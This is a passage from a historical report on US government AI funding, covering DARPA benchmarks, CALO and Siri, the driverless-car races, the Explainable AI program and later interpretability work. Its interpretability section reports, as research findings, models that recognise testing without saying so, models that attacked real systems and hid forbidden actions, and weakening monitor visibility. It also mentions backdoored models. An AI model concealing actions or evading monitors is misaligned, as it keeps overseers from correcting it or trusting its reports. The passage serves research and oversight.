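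The interviewees disagreed about whether the change was good. Some regretted that funders had dropped ideas that didn't score well immediately, notably neural networks, which stayed out of favour until about 2011. Others were glad to be rid of methods that people liked for their elegance but performed worse. Nearly all now considered benchmarks insufficient, though many still thought them necessary. One complained that a typical paper has to improve on the best score by "another 2%".

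Church, who helped bring about the statistical revival, came to have similar doubts. Few papers in the field included an evaluation in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later. He wrote that he and his colleagues had only wanted room for their kind of work, but "now there is no longer much room for anything else". Church and Kordoni (2022) argue in *Emerging Trends* that chasing the best score crowds out collaboration with other disciplines.

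The evidence that common tests made the field more honest is fairly strong, because they let anyone check claims that reviewers had previously taken on trust. DARPA's scores are harder to blame for all of the field's narrowing, because the field also grew from 715 published authors in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and people arriving from machine learning brought their own habits. But neural networks do show a weakness of the method. Their low scores may have accurately measured how well they worked at the time, with little data and slow computers, but were a poor guide to how well they would work later. A funder that relies on current scores needs some other reason to keep funding such ideas.

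### CALO and Siri

From 2003 to 2008, DARPA ran the Personalized Assistant that Learns program to develop software that could do much of an executive assistant's job, such as managing email, scheduling meetings and preparing documents. The software was meant to learn from its user instead of following fixed instructions. SRI International led one of the two main projects, CALO, short for Cognitive Agent that Learns and Organizes. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, writes in *DARPA’s Impact on AI* that it involved more than 400 researchers.

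The program also had tests, but they measured the whole assistant instead of ranking many groups on one narrow task. Every year, each team's assistant had to pass a "Go/No-Go" test of how much its performance improved after a week of learning. The former managers admit that this requirement was "often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive", although they think the pressure also led to new insights.

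Cheyer used the assistant every day, which eventually led to a lighter version and to Active Ontologies, a practical toolkit for connecting an assistant's components. As DARPA's funding wound down, SRI invested in an assistant for the iPhone and created a company, Siri. Its technical foundation was this toolkit from CALO, whereas the project's yearly tests had measured learning. Apple bought the company and built Siri into the iPhone 4S.

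Cheyer believes today's phone assistants would not exist without DARPA. The case is good for Siri, whose people and toolkit came from CALO. It is weaker for the assistants that Amazon, Google and others built later, because large companies had their own reasons to want an assistant once smartphones were common.

### Errors, privacy and misuse

The word error rate gives every word the same weight. If a system transcribes "were" as "are" in the question about Galveston, the officer will probably still get the right answer. If it transcribes "third" as "first", the officer gets the count for the wrong day. Both transcripts have an error rate of 12.5 percent. An average can also hide strange mistakes. Church and Hestness note that software for labelling parts of speech agrees with human judges about as often as the judges agree with one another, but makes some errors that no person would.

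Average error rates also depend on who is speaking. The March 1987 test of speaker-independent systems used recordings of ten people. Seven were men and nine were white, and the tenth person's race was not listed. The twelve speakers in June 1988 were more varied, with five women and three people who were not white, but all twelve had university degrees. By 1994 DARPA's evaluations included special tests for unusual speakers and unfamiliar microphones. One group found that its system made four times as many errors on speakers with foreign accents as on native speakers, then more than halved the error rate by adapting the system to each speaker. DARPA was therefore funding some assurance work, as well as some of the fixes.

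Speech researcher Jack Godfrey had noticed a gap between systems' scores on academic tests and their performance on the tasks sponsors cared about. Government funding also paid for work on this gap, and agencies encouraged research on adapting systems to new subjects and on "surprise languages". This work was meant to make the technology more widely useful, and it could reduce harmful errors as a side effect.

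Error rates don't measure the risk of misuse, which can grow as a system becomes more accurate. NIST has tested speaker recognition since 1996, and in 2009 and 2010 it ran a challenge on following one person across several cameras. More accurate systems help investigators find a suspect, but they equally help a government follow its critics.

CALO raised privacy questions even when it worked as intended, because it gathered its user's emails and documents, transcribed meetings and tracked what people had promised to do. *DARPA's Impact on AI* lists research areas including machine learning, reasoning, perception and dialogue, but not privacy or protection against misuse. Former managers wrote this short history and might have left out a small privacy project, but they would probably have mentioned a major one. DARPA could have measured at least part of the privacy problem, for example by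 planting confidential messages in a test user's email and counting how often the assistant revealed them to the wrong person.

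## The driverless vehicle races of 2004 to 2007

DARPA offered prizes in three races for driverless vehicles, in 2004, 2005 and 2007. A research grant or contract pays for work in advance, based on a proposal, while a prize pays only for a result, and anyone who meets the entry rules can try for it. The funder does not have to pick the right team beforehand and keeps the money if everyone fails. But entrants have to find the money for their work elsewhere, and most never win any of it back.

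The races grew out of the defence authorization act for 2001, in which Congress set a goal that one-third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The law, as quoted in DARPA's *Congressional Mandate*, called for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", which would have included vehicles that soldiers steered by radio, but DARPA asked for vehicles that drove themselves. It had tried to build one in the 1980s, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, as part of Strategic Computing. By 2002 more than a decade of military-funded research had produced only a few slow, clumsy prototypes, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, recall a consensus that the existing programs could not deliver what Congress wanted.

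Prizes were cheap for DARPA because it paid only part of what the research cost. In a report to Congress, DARPA (2006) put the cost of the 2005 race at about $7.8 million, plus a $2 million prize. Teams could not charge their expenses to a government contract. Stanford University's team relied on Volkswagen, Intel, a venture capital firm and other sponsors. More than 1,000 people worked on the 43 vehicles that reached the semi-finals, giving up much of their own time.

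### Two desert courses and a mock town

| Race | Course and time limit | Starters | Finishers | Prizes | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert, 10 hours | 15 | None | $1 million, unclaimed | None |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert, 10 hours | 23 | 5, one of them over the limit | $2 million | Stanley (Stanford), 6 hours 53 minutes |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles in a mock town, 6 hours | 11 | 6 | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 | Boss (Carnegie Mellon), about 4 hours |

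In the 2004 race, one vehicle crashed into a fence, another went into reverse when it came to sagebrush, and some never moved. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, about 7 miles, before it took a hairpin turn too fast. DARPA doubled the prize and scheduled another race. It also told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically complete the course, which persuaded Stanford's team to treat driving as a software problem.

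For the 2005 race, DARPA gave each team the route two hours before the start, as a list of 2,935 map points with a speed limit and a permitted width for each stretch. The vehicles had to find the road and avoid obstacles, but they did not have to choose a route. They did not have to handle traffic either, because officials paused the slower vehicle whenever a faster one needed to pass. Stanley, a converted Volkswagen Touareg, averaged 19.1 miles per hour. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles and one from Louisiana also finished within ten hours. A fifth vehicle, the large truck TerraMax, finished the next day after DARPA stopped it at sunset to protect the crew following it. All but one of the 23 starters went farther than any vehicle had in 2004.

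The Urban Challenge of 2007 was partly a prize and partly a conventional program. In its announcement, DARPA (2006) offered selected teams up to $1 million each to develop their technology, in return for limited government rights to use it. Other teams could enter without this money. The final took place on a closed air force base in Victorville, California, where the robots had to merge, park and take turns at intersections alongside one another and 30 cars driven by professionals. DARPA gave the teams a map two days ahead but told them which checkpoints to visit only five minutes before the start.

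Almost half the field was out of the race by mid-morning. Stanford's Junior crossed the line first, a minute ahead of Carnegie Mellon's Boss, but the robots had started one at a time, and Boss had been about 20 minutes faster, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Winning also depended on how well the robots drove. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 DARPA officials judged the driving with copies of the California Driver Handbook.

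### How Stanley found the road

Stanley carried five laser rangefinders on its roof, tilted down at different angles. With each sweep, a laser measured the distance to 181 points ahead, and the software combined the sweeps into a three-dimensional picture as the car moved. The software divided the ground into small squares and searched each one for two nearby points whose heights differed by more than a critical amount, such as 15 centimetres. If it found a pair, it marked the square as an obstacle. Otherwise it marked the square as drivable, or as unknown if no laser had reached it.

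This rule failed badly because the software never knew the car's exact tilt. An error of half a degree shifts the measured height of a point 30 metres away by about 26 centimetres, which is enough to put an imaginary obstacle on a flat road. In tests the rule marked 12.6 percent of drivable ground as obstacles. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, explain that the height errors were larger when more time had passed between the two measurements, because the estimate of the car's position and tilt drifted. They therefore treated the height difference, Δz, as uncertain, with a variance that grew in proportion to the time between the measurements. The software marked an obstacle only if

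P(|Δz| > δ) > α

where δ is the critical height and α is the required probability. A 20-centimetre step between two points measured almost at once is probably a rock. If the measurements are further apart in time, the same step may just be drift.

The team used machine learning to set δ, α and the model's other parameters. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the software labelled the strip it had covered as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. It then adjusted one parameter at a time and kept each change that made its map fit the labels better. The labels were rough, since much of the ground beside the road was also flat. Even so, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as obstacles fell from 12.6 to 0.002 percent on separate test data. The share of roadside marked as obstacles hardly changed, so the improvement did not come simply from marking fewer obstacles everywhere.

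The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough to drive at 25 miles per hour, but the team thought the car would need to reach 35 to finish in time. A camera could see more than 70 metres, but a road's colour in the image changes with the light, the surface and the dust on the lens. So the software located a patch of ground in the camera image that the lasers had just shown to be drivable, and used its pixels as examples of road. It summarised their colours as a few clusters, each a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over red, green and blue values. It then labelled more distant pixels as road if their colour was close to one of the clusters and they were connected to the patch. The software kept updating its examples as the car moved, and it adapted in under a second when Stanley drove from pavement onto grass.

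The team did not use the camera to steer, because harmless changes of colour could look like the edge of the road. If the camera detected no clear road within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles per hour and relied on its lasers. Stanley may still have won because of the camera. Thrun and colleagues estimate that Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes without it, and Sandstorm's time was only about 11 minutes longer than Stanley's actual time.

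### Keeping the races safe

DARPA took many precautions to keep the vehicles from hurting anyone. In 2005 its staff visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs on a short obstacle course. They then tested the 43 semi-finalists for eight days at a speedway. DARPA gave each semi-finalist a radio-controlled emergency stop that let officials halt the vehicle from a distance, and tested the device before the vehicle drove itself. On race day no one rode in the vehicles, staff controlled access to the route, and a crew with a stop switch followed each vehicle.

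Traffic made the 2007 race more dangerous. DARPA put up more than four miles of barriers, fitted the human-driven cars with safety cages and racing seats, and could stop every robot on the course at once. The *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* from Austin Robot Technology, one of the entrants, describes a mechanical emergency stop that did not depend on software. A robot hit a human-driven car only once in eight days of qualifying. In the final, officials stopped TerraMax moments before it would have driven into a building.

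These safeguards let DARPA run an event with vehicles it expected to fail. Proving that a vehicle is safe on an open road, with no barriers or chase crew, instead requires estimating how often it would fail, under which conditions and with what consequences.

Ford engineers and their partners, whose vehicles reached the finals in 2005 and 2007, made a rough attempt at the first part. McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, assumed that failures happen at random at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of driving x miles without one is then

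P = e^(−rx)

In 2005, 5 of 23 vehicles completed 132 miles, which gives a failure rate of −ln(5/23) / 132, or 0.012 per mile. In 2007, 6 of 11 completed about 60 miles, which gives 0.010. Both rates are roughly one failure every 100 miles. American drivers averaged 1.1 million miles per injury and 69 million miles per death. The engineers concluded that people were about 10,000 times better at preventing minor accidents and perhaps a million times better at avoiding fatal ones. The comparison is loose because the samples are tiny and many robots dropped out without hitting anything, but the gap is so large that a much better estimate would hardly change the conclusion.

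Even the winner, Stanley, had faults that testing had not removed. It drove its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure that required a human driver to step in, but during the race its laser data stalled 17 times. In four of these cases, it swerved significantly to avoid obstacles that did not exist, once onto the bank beside the road. The swerve did no harm because the bank was drivable and the road was empty, but in traffic it could have killed someone.

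DARPA does not appear to have funded separate research on proving the vehicles safe. Its account of the $7.8 million spent in 2005 lists site visits, radio networks, leased pickup trucks and biological surveys of the desert, but no research on vehicle safety. In 2007 teams could spend development money on safety engineering, and had a reason to because DARPA penalised traffic violations. That improved the vehicles' behaviour in the test but did not produce a method for showing they would behave well elsewhere.

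The closest thing to assurance research was a joint investigation by MIT and Cornell engineers after their robots collided at low speed in the 2007 final. In *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, Fletcher, Teller and colleagues traced the root causes to the designs of both systems. They also noted that human drivers use eye contact to sort out slow, close encounters, which robots can't do. The paper lists DARPA's Urban Challenge as a sponsor, so public money paid for this study. But DARPA did not start Assured Autonomy, a dedicated program on assurance for learning systems, until a decade later.

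### From the races to an industry

Google started its driverless car project in 2009, largely with people from the top two teams of 2007. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's entry, ran the project. Michael Montemerlo, Dmitri Dolgov and Anthony Levandowski also joined, and *The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) lists all three as authors with Thrun. Chris Urmson, Bryan Salesky and Dave Ferguson came from Carnegie Mellon's team. The project became the company Waymo in 2016, and Dolgov has been its co-chief executive since 2021.

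Others went on to start companies. Urmson co-founded Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, Ferguson co-founded the delivery-robot company Nuro, and Salesky co-founded Argo AI, which Ford backed until it closed in 2022. Levandowski left to start a truck company that Uber bought. Jesse Levinson, another member of the Stanford team, co-founded Zoox, which Amazon now owns.

Equipment also spread between teams. In 2005 a small Californian entrant called Team DAD covered only 26 miles, but its vehicle had a new rotating unit whose 64 laser sensors scanned in every direction. The builders' company, Velodyne, sold a version of the unit, and Boss carried one in 2007. A conventional funding program might well have rejected Team DAD because it lacked the standing of Stanford or Carnegie Mellon.

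The former DARPA managers overstated the agency's role when they wrote that autonomous vehicles might never have existed without its leaders. In the 1990s Ernst Dickmanns's group in Germany had cars driving themselves in motorway traffic, and in 1995 a Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for most of a trip across the United States while a person worked the pedals. Stanley's software drew on published work from that period. Carmakers were already selling adaptive cruise control, and computers and sensors were getting cheaper regardless of what DARPA did. The agency's own account is more modest, with DARPA (2014) describing the longer-term aim of the first race as accelerating the technology's development.

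The races probably accelerated the development of driverless cars by several years. Vehicles went from driving 7 miles to driving 132 in 19 months, after a decade of slow progress under ordinary contracts. Carmakers' plans also make it fairly clear what would have happened without the races. McBride and colleagues wrote in 2008 that they did not expect mass-produced, fully autonomous cars in the foreseeable future. They expected car companies to add features that warned drivers, then helped them, and only gradually took over. Google aimed for full autonomy from the start, and without the races it would have had far fewer people who had already built a car that could drive itself through a town.

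The military gained less from the races. Oshkosh, the manufacturer behind TerraMax, adapted its technology for an Army supply truck and demonstrated the truck in January 2006, but the armed forces fell far short of Congress's goal for 2015. DARPA still used the competition format again, for disaster-response robots and automated network defence.

### Safety cases and driverless services

Companies, standards bodies and regulators did most of the later work on showing that driverless cars were safe. They increasingly relied on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For example, a company might argue that its cars can drive safely on the streets of Phoenix in dry weather, and support this with simulations, road tests and an analysis of what happens when a sensor fails.

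The need became obvious in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person behind the wheel was supposed to intervene but was not watching the road. Federal investigators found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In 2020 the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a standard that sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover but does not set a maximum crash rate. Waymo and Aurora have published their own frameworks for safety cases.

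American regulators have relied more on permits and crash reports. California requires separate permits for testing without a driver and for commercial service, and since 2021 the federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal official has to approve a safety case before a service opens. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, after another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

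By early 2026 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and Baidu ran a similar service in China. Waymo compared its 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 with human driving in the same areas and found about 90 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. That is a large improvement on one failure every 100 miles. The record is still too short to draw firm conclusions about deaths. At the rate McBride and colleagues used, 14.5 deaths per billion miles, human drivers would cause about 1.8 deaths over 127 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have roughly a one-in-six chance of causing none.

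Averages can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past school buses stopped for children.

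## The Explainable AI program, 2017–2021

In August 2016 DARPA invited proposals for a program called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), whose main goal was to help some military users judge an AI system's decisions. For example, an intelligence analyst has to decide whether to report a video clip that software has flagged, and an officer who sends out a drone has to know which missions it can handle. Both need to know why the system does what it does, whereas DARPA could judge its driverless vehicle races by what the vehicles did.

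Explainability means making an AI system's outputs understandable to the person who uses them. It works as a safeguard if it lets that person catch mistakes. For example, an analyst who can see that the software mistook a shadow for a truck can discard the clip. DARPA also expected opaque systems to be less useful to the military, so it wanted explanations to build trust as well as reveal mistakes. It aimed for "appropriate trust", meaning that users rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

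### What DARPA asked for

DARPA spent a year surveying researchers and planning the program under David Gunning, who had earlier led the one that produced CALO. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for prospective applicants, listed questions that a user should be able to answer about a system, such as "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" Gunning expected to fund 8 to 12 technical teams at $800,000 to $2 million each per year. Each would combine a machine learning group with a group that studied how people use computers. At those rates, the eleven teams DARPA chose would have cost $35 million to $88 million over four years.

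The slides included a chart of prediction accuracy against explainability, with deep neural networks at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees, which make predictions through a series of simple questions, at the other. Gunning marked the chart "notional", and it contained no measurements, but DARPA assumed that making a system more explainable would usually make it less accurate, and asked for techniques that would reduce the loss.

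Applicants could modify neural networks to learn features that are easier to explain, use models with a clearer structure from the start, or build a simpler approximation of an opaque model.

### The teams and their tests

Work began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the teams divided up two problem areas. "Analytics" meant finding things of interest in images, video and text, and "autonomy" meant controlling simulated drones, vehicles or characters in games.

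| Lead organisation | Main approach | Problem area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of California, Berkeley | Extra networks that explain decisions, and explanations that allow for what the user believes | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | A causal model, built by adding and removing concepts and watching the effect | Both |
| University of California, Los Angeles | A map of a scene's parts and causes that the user can ask about | Both |
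| Oregon State University | A second network that explains each choice made by the first | Autonomy |
| Palo Alto Research Center | A vocabulary shared by the drone's software and its user | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Tracing a system's choices to the training data behind them | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Answers about images, shown with the visual evidence | Analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Neurons labelled with concepts, and explanations in words | Analytics |
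| University of Texas at Dallas | Models built from logic and probability | Analytics |
| Texas A&M University | Simple models that imitate deep networks | Analytics |
| Rutgers University | Training examples chosen to explain a decision | Analytics |

DARPA funded a twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to study the psychology of explanation. It would summarise what psychologists already knew, turn this into a computational model that could predict which explanations would work, and check the predictions against the other teams' results.

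The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the program. It planned to test people under four conditions: using a system with full explanations, with partial explanations or with none, and using a standard system that could not explain itself. The teams would measure whether users liked the explanations, could predict the system's behaviour, did their own task better and knew when to trust the system. Gunning and Aha argued that only experiments with people could measure whether an explanation worked.

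### Three techniques

Suppose a neural network reports that a photo of a street contains a bicycle, and the user wants to know why.

A saliency map colours the parts of the photo that most affected the answer. Raytheon BBN's team used a version called gradient-weighted class activation mapping. An image network produces many grids of numbers, called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the photo. The software first works out how much the "bicycle" score would rise if the values in a given map rose slightly. The average of this effect across the map becomes the map's weight, w. The software then multiplies each map, A, by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

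heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

If two maps have weights of 2 and −1, a spot on the front wheel where their values are 0.8 and 0.1 gets a heat of 1.5. A patch of sky where the values are 0.1 and 0.6 comes to −0.4, which the software sets to zero. The software then stretches the grid of heat values to the size of the photo and lays it on top.

The user can now see that the network relied on the area around the wheel, but not whether it responded to the spokes, a painted cycle lane behind them, or something else there. Some saliency maps also poorly reflect what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned values with random ones and found that some saliency methods still produced much the same maps.

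Network dissection, which researchers at MIT developed, gives names to the patterns inside the network. It needs a large set of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each of many concepts, such as wheels, grass and windows. The software runs all the images through the network and records where one unit (an artificial neuron or its feature map) responds most strongly, typically the top half a percent of its responses. It compares those regions with the marked regions for every concept:

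overlap score = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

If a unit's strong responses cover 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 800, and 600 pixels are in both, the score is 600 / 1,200, or 0.5. The unit is named after the concept with the highest score, if that score passes a minimum. Raytheon BBN's system could then explain that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

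This method can find only concepts that someone has marked. A match also doesn't prove that the network uses the unit to recognise bicycles. To test that, researchers can switch the unit off and see what changes. The MIT group did this with image-generating networks and found that switching off "tree" units removed trees from the pictures.

The third technique treats the network as a black box and approximates it with something simpler. The best-known version is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The software divides the photo into regions, hides different combinations of them and records the network's score each time. Suppose the full photo scores 0.90. It scores 0.30 without the wheels, 0.70 without the handlebars, 0.88 without the road, and 0.10 without both wheels and handlebars. The software then looks for a simple formula that fits these scores, giving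 more weight to versions that resemble the original. Here one formula fits all five exactly:

score = 0.08 + 0.60 × wheels + 0.20 × handlebars + 0.02 × road

Each region counts as 1 if visible and 0 if hidden, so the wheels mattered most. LIME works on any model, including one whose inner workings are secret, but the formula describes the network only for images similar to this photo. It can also miss how features work together, because it adds up a separate contribution from each region. If the network reported a bicycle whenever it saw either wheels or handlebars, hiding one of them would not change its answer but hiding both would, and no sum of separate contributions can reproduce that pattern.

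### What the managers reported in 2021

When the program ended, its managers counted about 12,700 participants in its user studies. Researchers guided around 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The total is large for this kind of research, but people recruited online may not use explanations the way a trained analyst would.

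DARPA had planned to test all the teams on common problems in the second phase, much as it had with speech recognition. It dropped this plan because the managers decided they would learn more from a variety of approaches on different problems. The Naval Research Laboratory instead developed a system for scoring the design of each team's user study, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. This probably made the experiments better, and it didn't push the teams to narrow their work to improve a single score. But without common tests, nobody could tell which of the eleven approaches helped users most.

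The psychology team reviewed the literature and produced descriptive models of how explanation works, which helped the other teams design their studies. It did not produce a computational model, which the program's managers called "a bridge too far". Without one, the teams could not predict whether an explanation would help, and had to test each one on people.

The managers also found evidence against the trade-off between accuracy and explainability assumed in 2016. Training a system to produce explanations sometimes improved its accuracy, because the explanations gave it more information to learn from. For example, a network that must point to the wheels as well as report "bicycle" is less likely to rely on the cycle lane in the image. The managers did not expect accuracy to improve in every case. A system can also become more accurate without its user making better decisions.

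Berkeley's team found that people trusted a system more if it could take their advice as well as explain itself. The program managers called this intriguing and expected users to prefer systems they could quickly correct. Accepting corrections is useful in itself because it gives users a way to act on an explanation, but greater trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

### Whether explanations help people decide

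The most recent large test of this question is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many experiments. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them gave different groups of people different kinds of help with either/or decisions and counted how many they got right. The result is a standardised difference, g:

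g = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from person to person. If it is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means that people given explanations made the right decision 5 percentage points more often, on average, than people without them.

In the first comparison, which covered 4,589 participants, people who received an AI system's prediction and an explanation did better than people who received no help (g = 0.52, 95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). This moderate benefit combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. If the AI is more accurate than most of the participants, they could improve just by copying its answers.

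Haag therefore also compared people who saw predictions with explanations to people who saw only the predictions. Across 7,706 participants, g was 0.09, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.16. In the example above, that is less than one percentage point. Even this may be too high, because the studies with the highest risk of bias, from problems such as unclear random assignment, had an average g of 0.28, against 0.05 for those with the lowest risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

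The form of the explanation made no statistically significant difference. The effect size (g) was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features mattered (as saliency maps and LIME do), 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for "counterfactual" explanations, which show what would have changed the answer. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task. A doctor classifying a medical image may benefit from seeing which area mattered but have no use for a list of hypothetical changes.

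Some experiments found that explanations did harm. In an investment task described by Haag, explanations changed how people weighed the available information and sometimes led to worse decisions. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more confident in an AI system and more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. This is close to the opposite of appropriate trust, and satisfaction surveys would not reveal it.

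The meta-analysis does not settle whether DARPA's program achieved its goal. Haag measured only accuracy and excluded studies that asked people to predict what a model would do, which is what DARPA wanted users to be able to do. Explanations may help more with those predictions. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps quite often had no effect on performance or even worsened it, but that benefits were more common when people had to judge the AI rather than the image. An explanation may therefore be more useful to someone testing a system before deployment than to DARPA's main intended user, who would use the system to make hundreds of quick decisions.

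### Joining a field already under way

The managers described the program as a catalyst for research on explanation, both inside and outside it. The timing supports a modest version of this claim, because three techniques predated the program and so would have existed without it. Researchers were using early saliency methods by 2013. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME early in 2016, months before the solicitation, and the managers listed it among the ideas already emerging when they planned the program. The MIT group posted its paper on network dissection in April 2017, a month before the program began.

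The program did not produce the most widely used methods either. According to Haag, the approaches that researchers cite most often include LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides credit among a model's inputs. Both came from the University of Washington, which led none of the program's eleven teams. Companies and universities had other reasons to work on the problem. Neural networks were spreading into medicine and lending, and the European Union had adopted a data protection law in 2016 that gave people certain rights to information about automated decisions.

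DARPA's support for user studies was more distinctive. Machine learning researchers could easily publish a new kind of heat map without testing whether it helped anyone, and the program paid them to work with psychologists to test this. Without that money, researchers would probably have run far fewer large experiments in those years. User testing did not spread through the whole field, though. Of the 221 articles that Haag's first search identified for full reading, 83 did not measure how well people performed a task.

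The program also left behind a public collection of software, data and papers. One team's tool for examining poisoned training data was applied to data from TrojAI, an IARPA program on hidden backdoors in AI models.

### Interpretability in company laboratories

Much of the work on understanding AI systems has now shifted to interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a trained model, mainly for researchers and auditors. An auditor might want to know whether a model is concealing something, which an explanation written for its ordinary user might not reveal. DARPA's managers had little reason to prioritise this in 2021, when they wrote that the AI apocalypse had "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity".

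Network dissection is the clearest link between the program's research and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. Both try to identify what individual units do. David Bau, who helped develop network dissection, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) with many other researchers, including some from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profit groups and universities such as Harvard and MIT. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI, and later Olah's team at Anthropic, did much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability. Both companies had large models to study and a reason to understand them, so it is hard to argue that this research depended on DARPA.

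The early goal of mechanistic interpretability was a complete account of how a network works. One obstacle was that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers' main explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones. Many researchers therefore stopped trying to interpret neurons directly and trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed signals into single concepts.

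The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. But Nanda had come to think its most ambitious vision was probably dead. In December 2025 his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from reverse-engineering to problems it could test on current models. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on models that recognise when someone is testing them. In that research, a simple technique called steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity, had worked better than more complex methods.

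Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more hopeful about understanding whole networks. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. His preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, used better tools and found one main job for roughly 90 percent of neuron poles, his term for the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output. He estimates that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained, although these numbers depend on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also found that neurons have concise descriptions and behave predictably.

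If this holds up, researchers may be able to study the same units that network dissection labelled a decade ago. But they could know what most neurons do and still not know what a model will do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the field's original purposes was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's response to ordinary text may fail in those situations. The writer also notes that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the methods work on models with secret designs.

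Other new tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to turn a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method uncovered cases in which the model's internal activity reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

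The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the describing model can invent thoughts, and that a reader can't trace which part of the activity produced a given phrase. DARPA's teams faced a similar problem with explanations that sounded convincing, and a similar remedy is to test whether the explanation helps someone do a job. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test with AI agents instead of people. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

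Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. On December 3, 2026, it announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had shifted from trying to understand networks fully to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for human or automated monitors to read. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what the models were "thinking" when they did so. Anthropic already uses monitors based on interpretability tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

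## Assurance and robustness programs for machine learning since 2017

From 2017 onwards, three American programs funded protections that rely less on users catching mistakes than explanations do. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program looked for ways to show that vehicles controlled partly by neural networks were safe. DARPA's GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) program worked on defences against inputs designed to fool a network. IARPA's TrojAI program tried to detect hidden backdoors in finished models. All three aimed mainly at assurance or safeguards, which few earlier government AI programs did.

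### Why older certification fails

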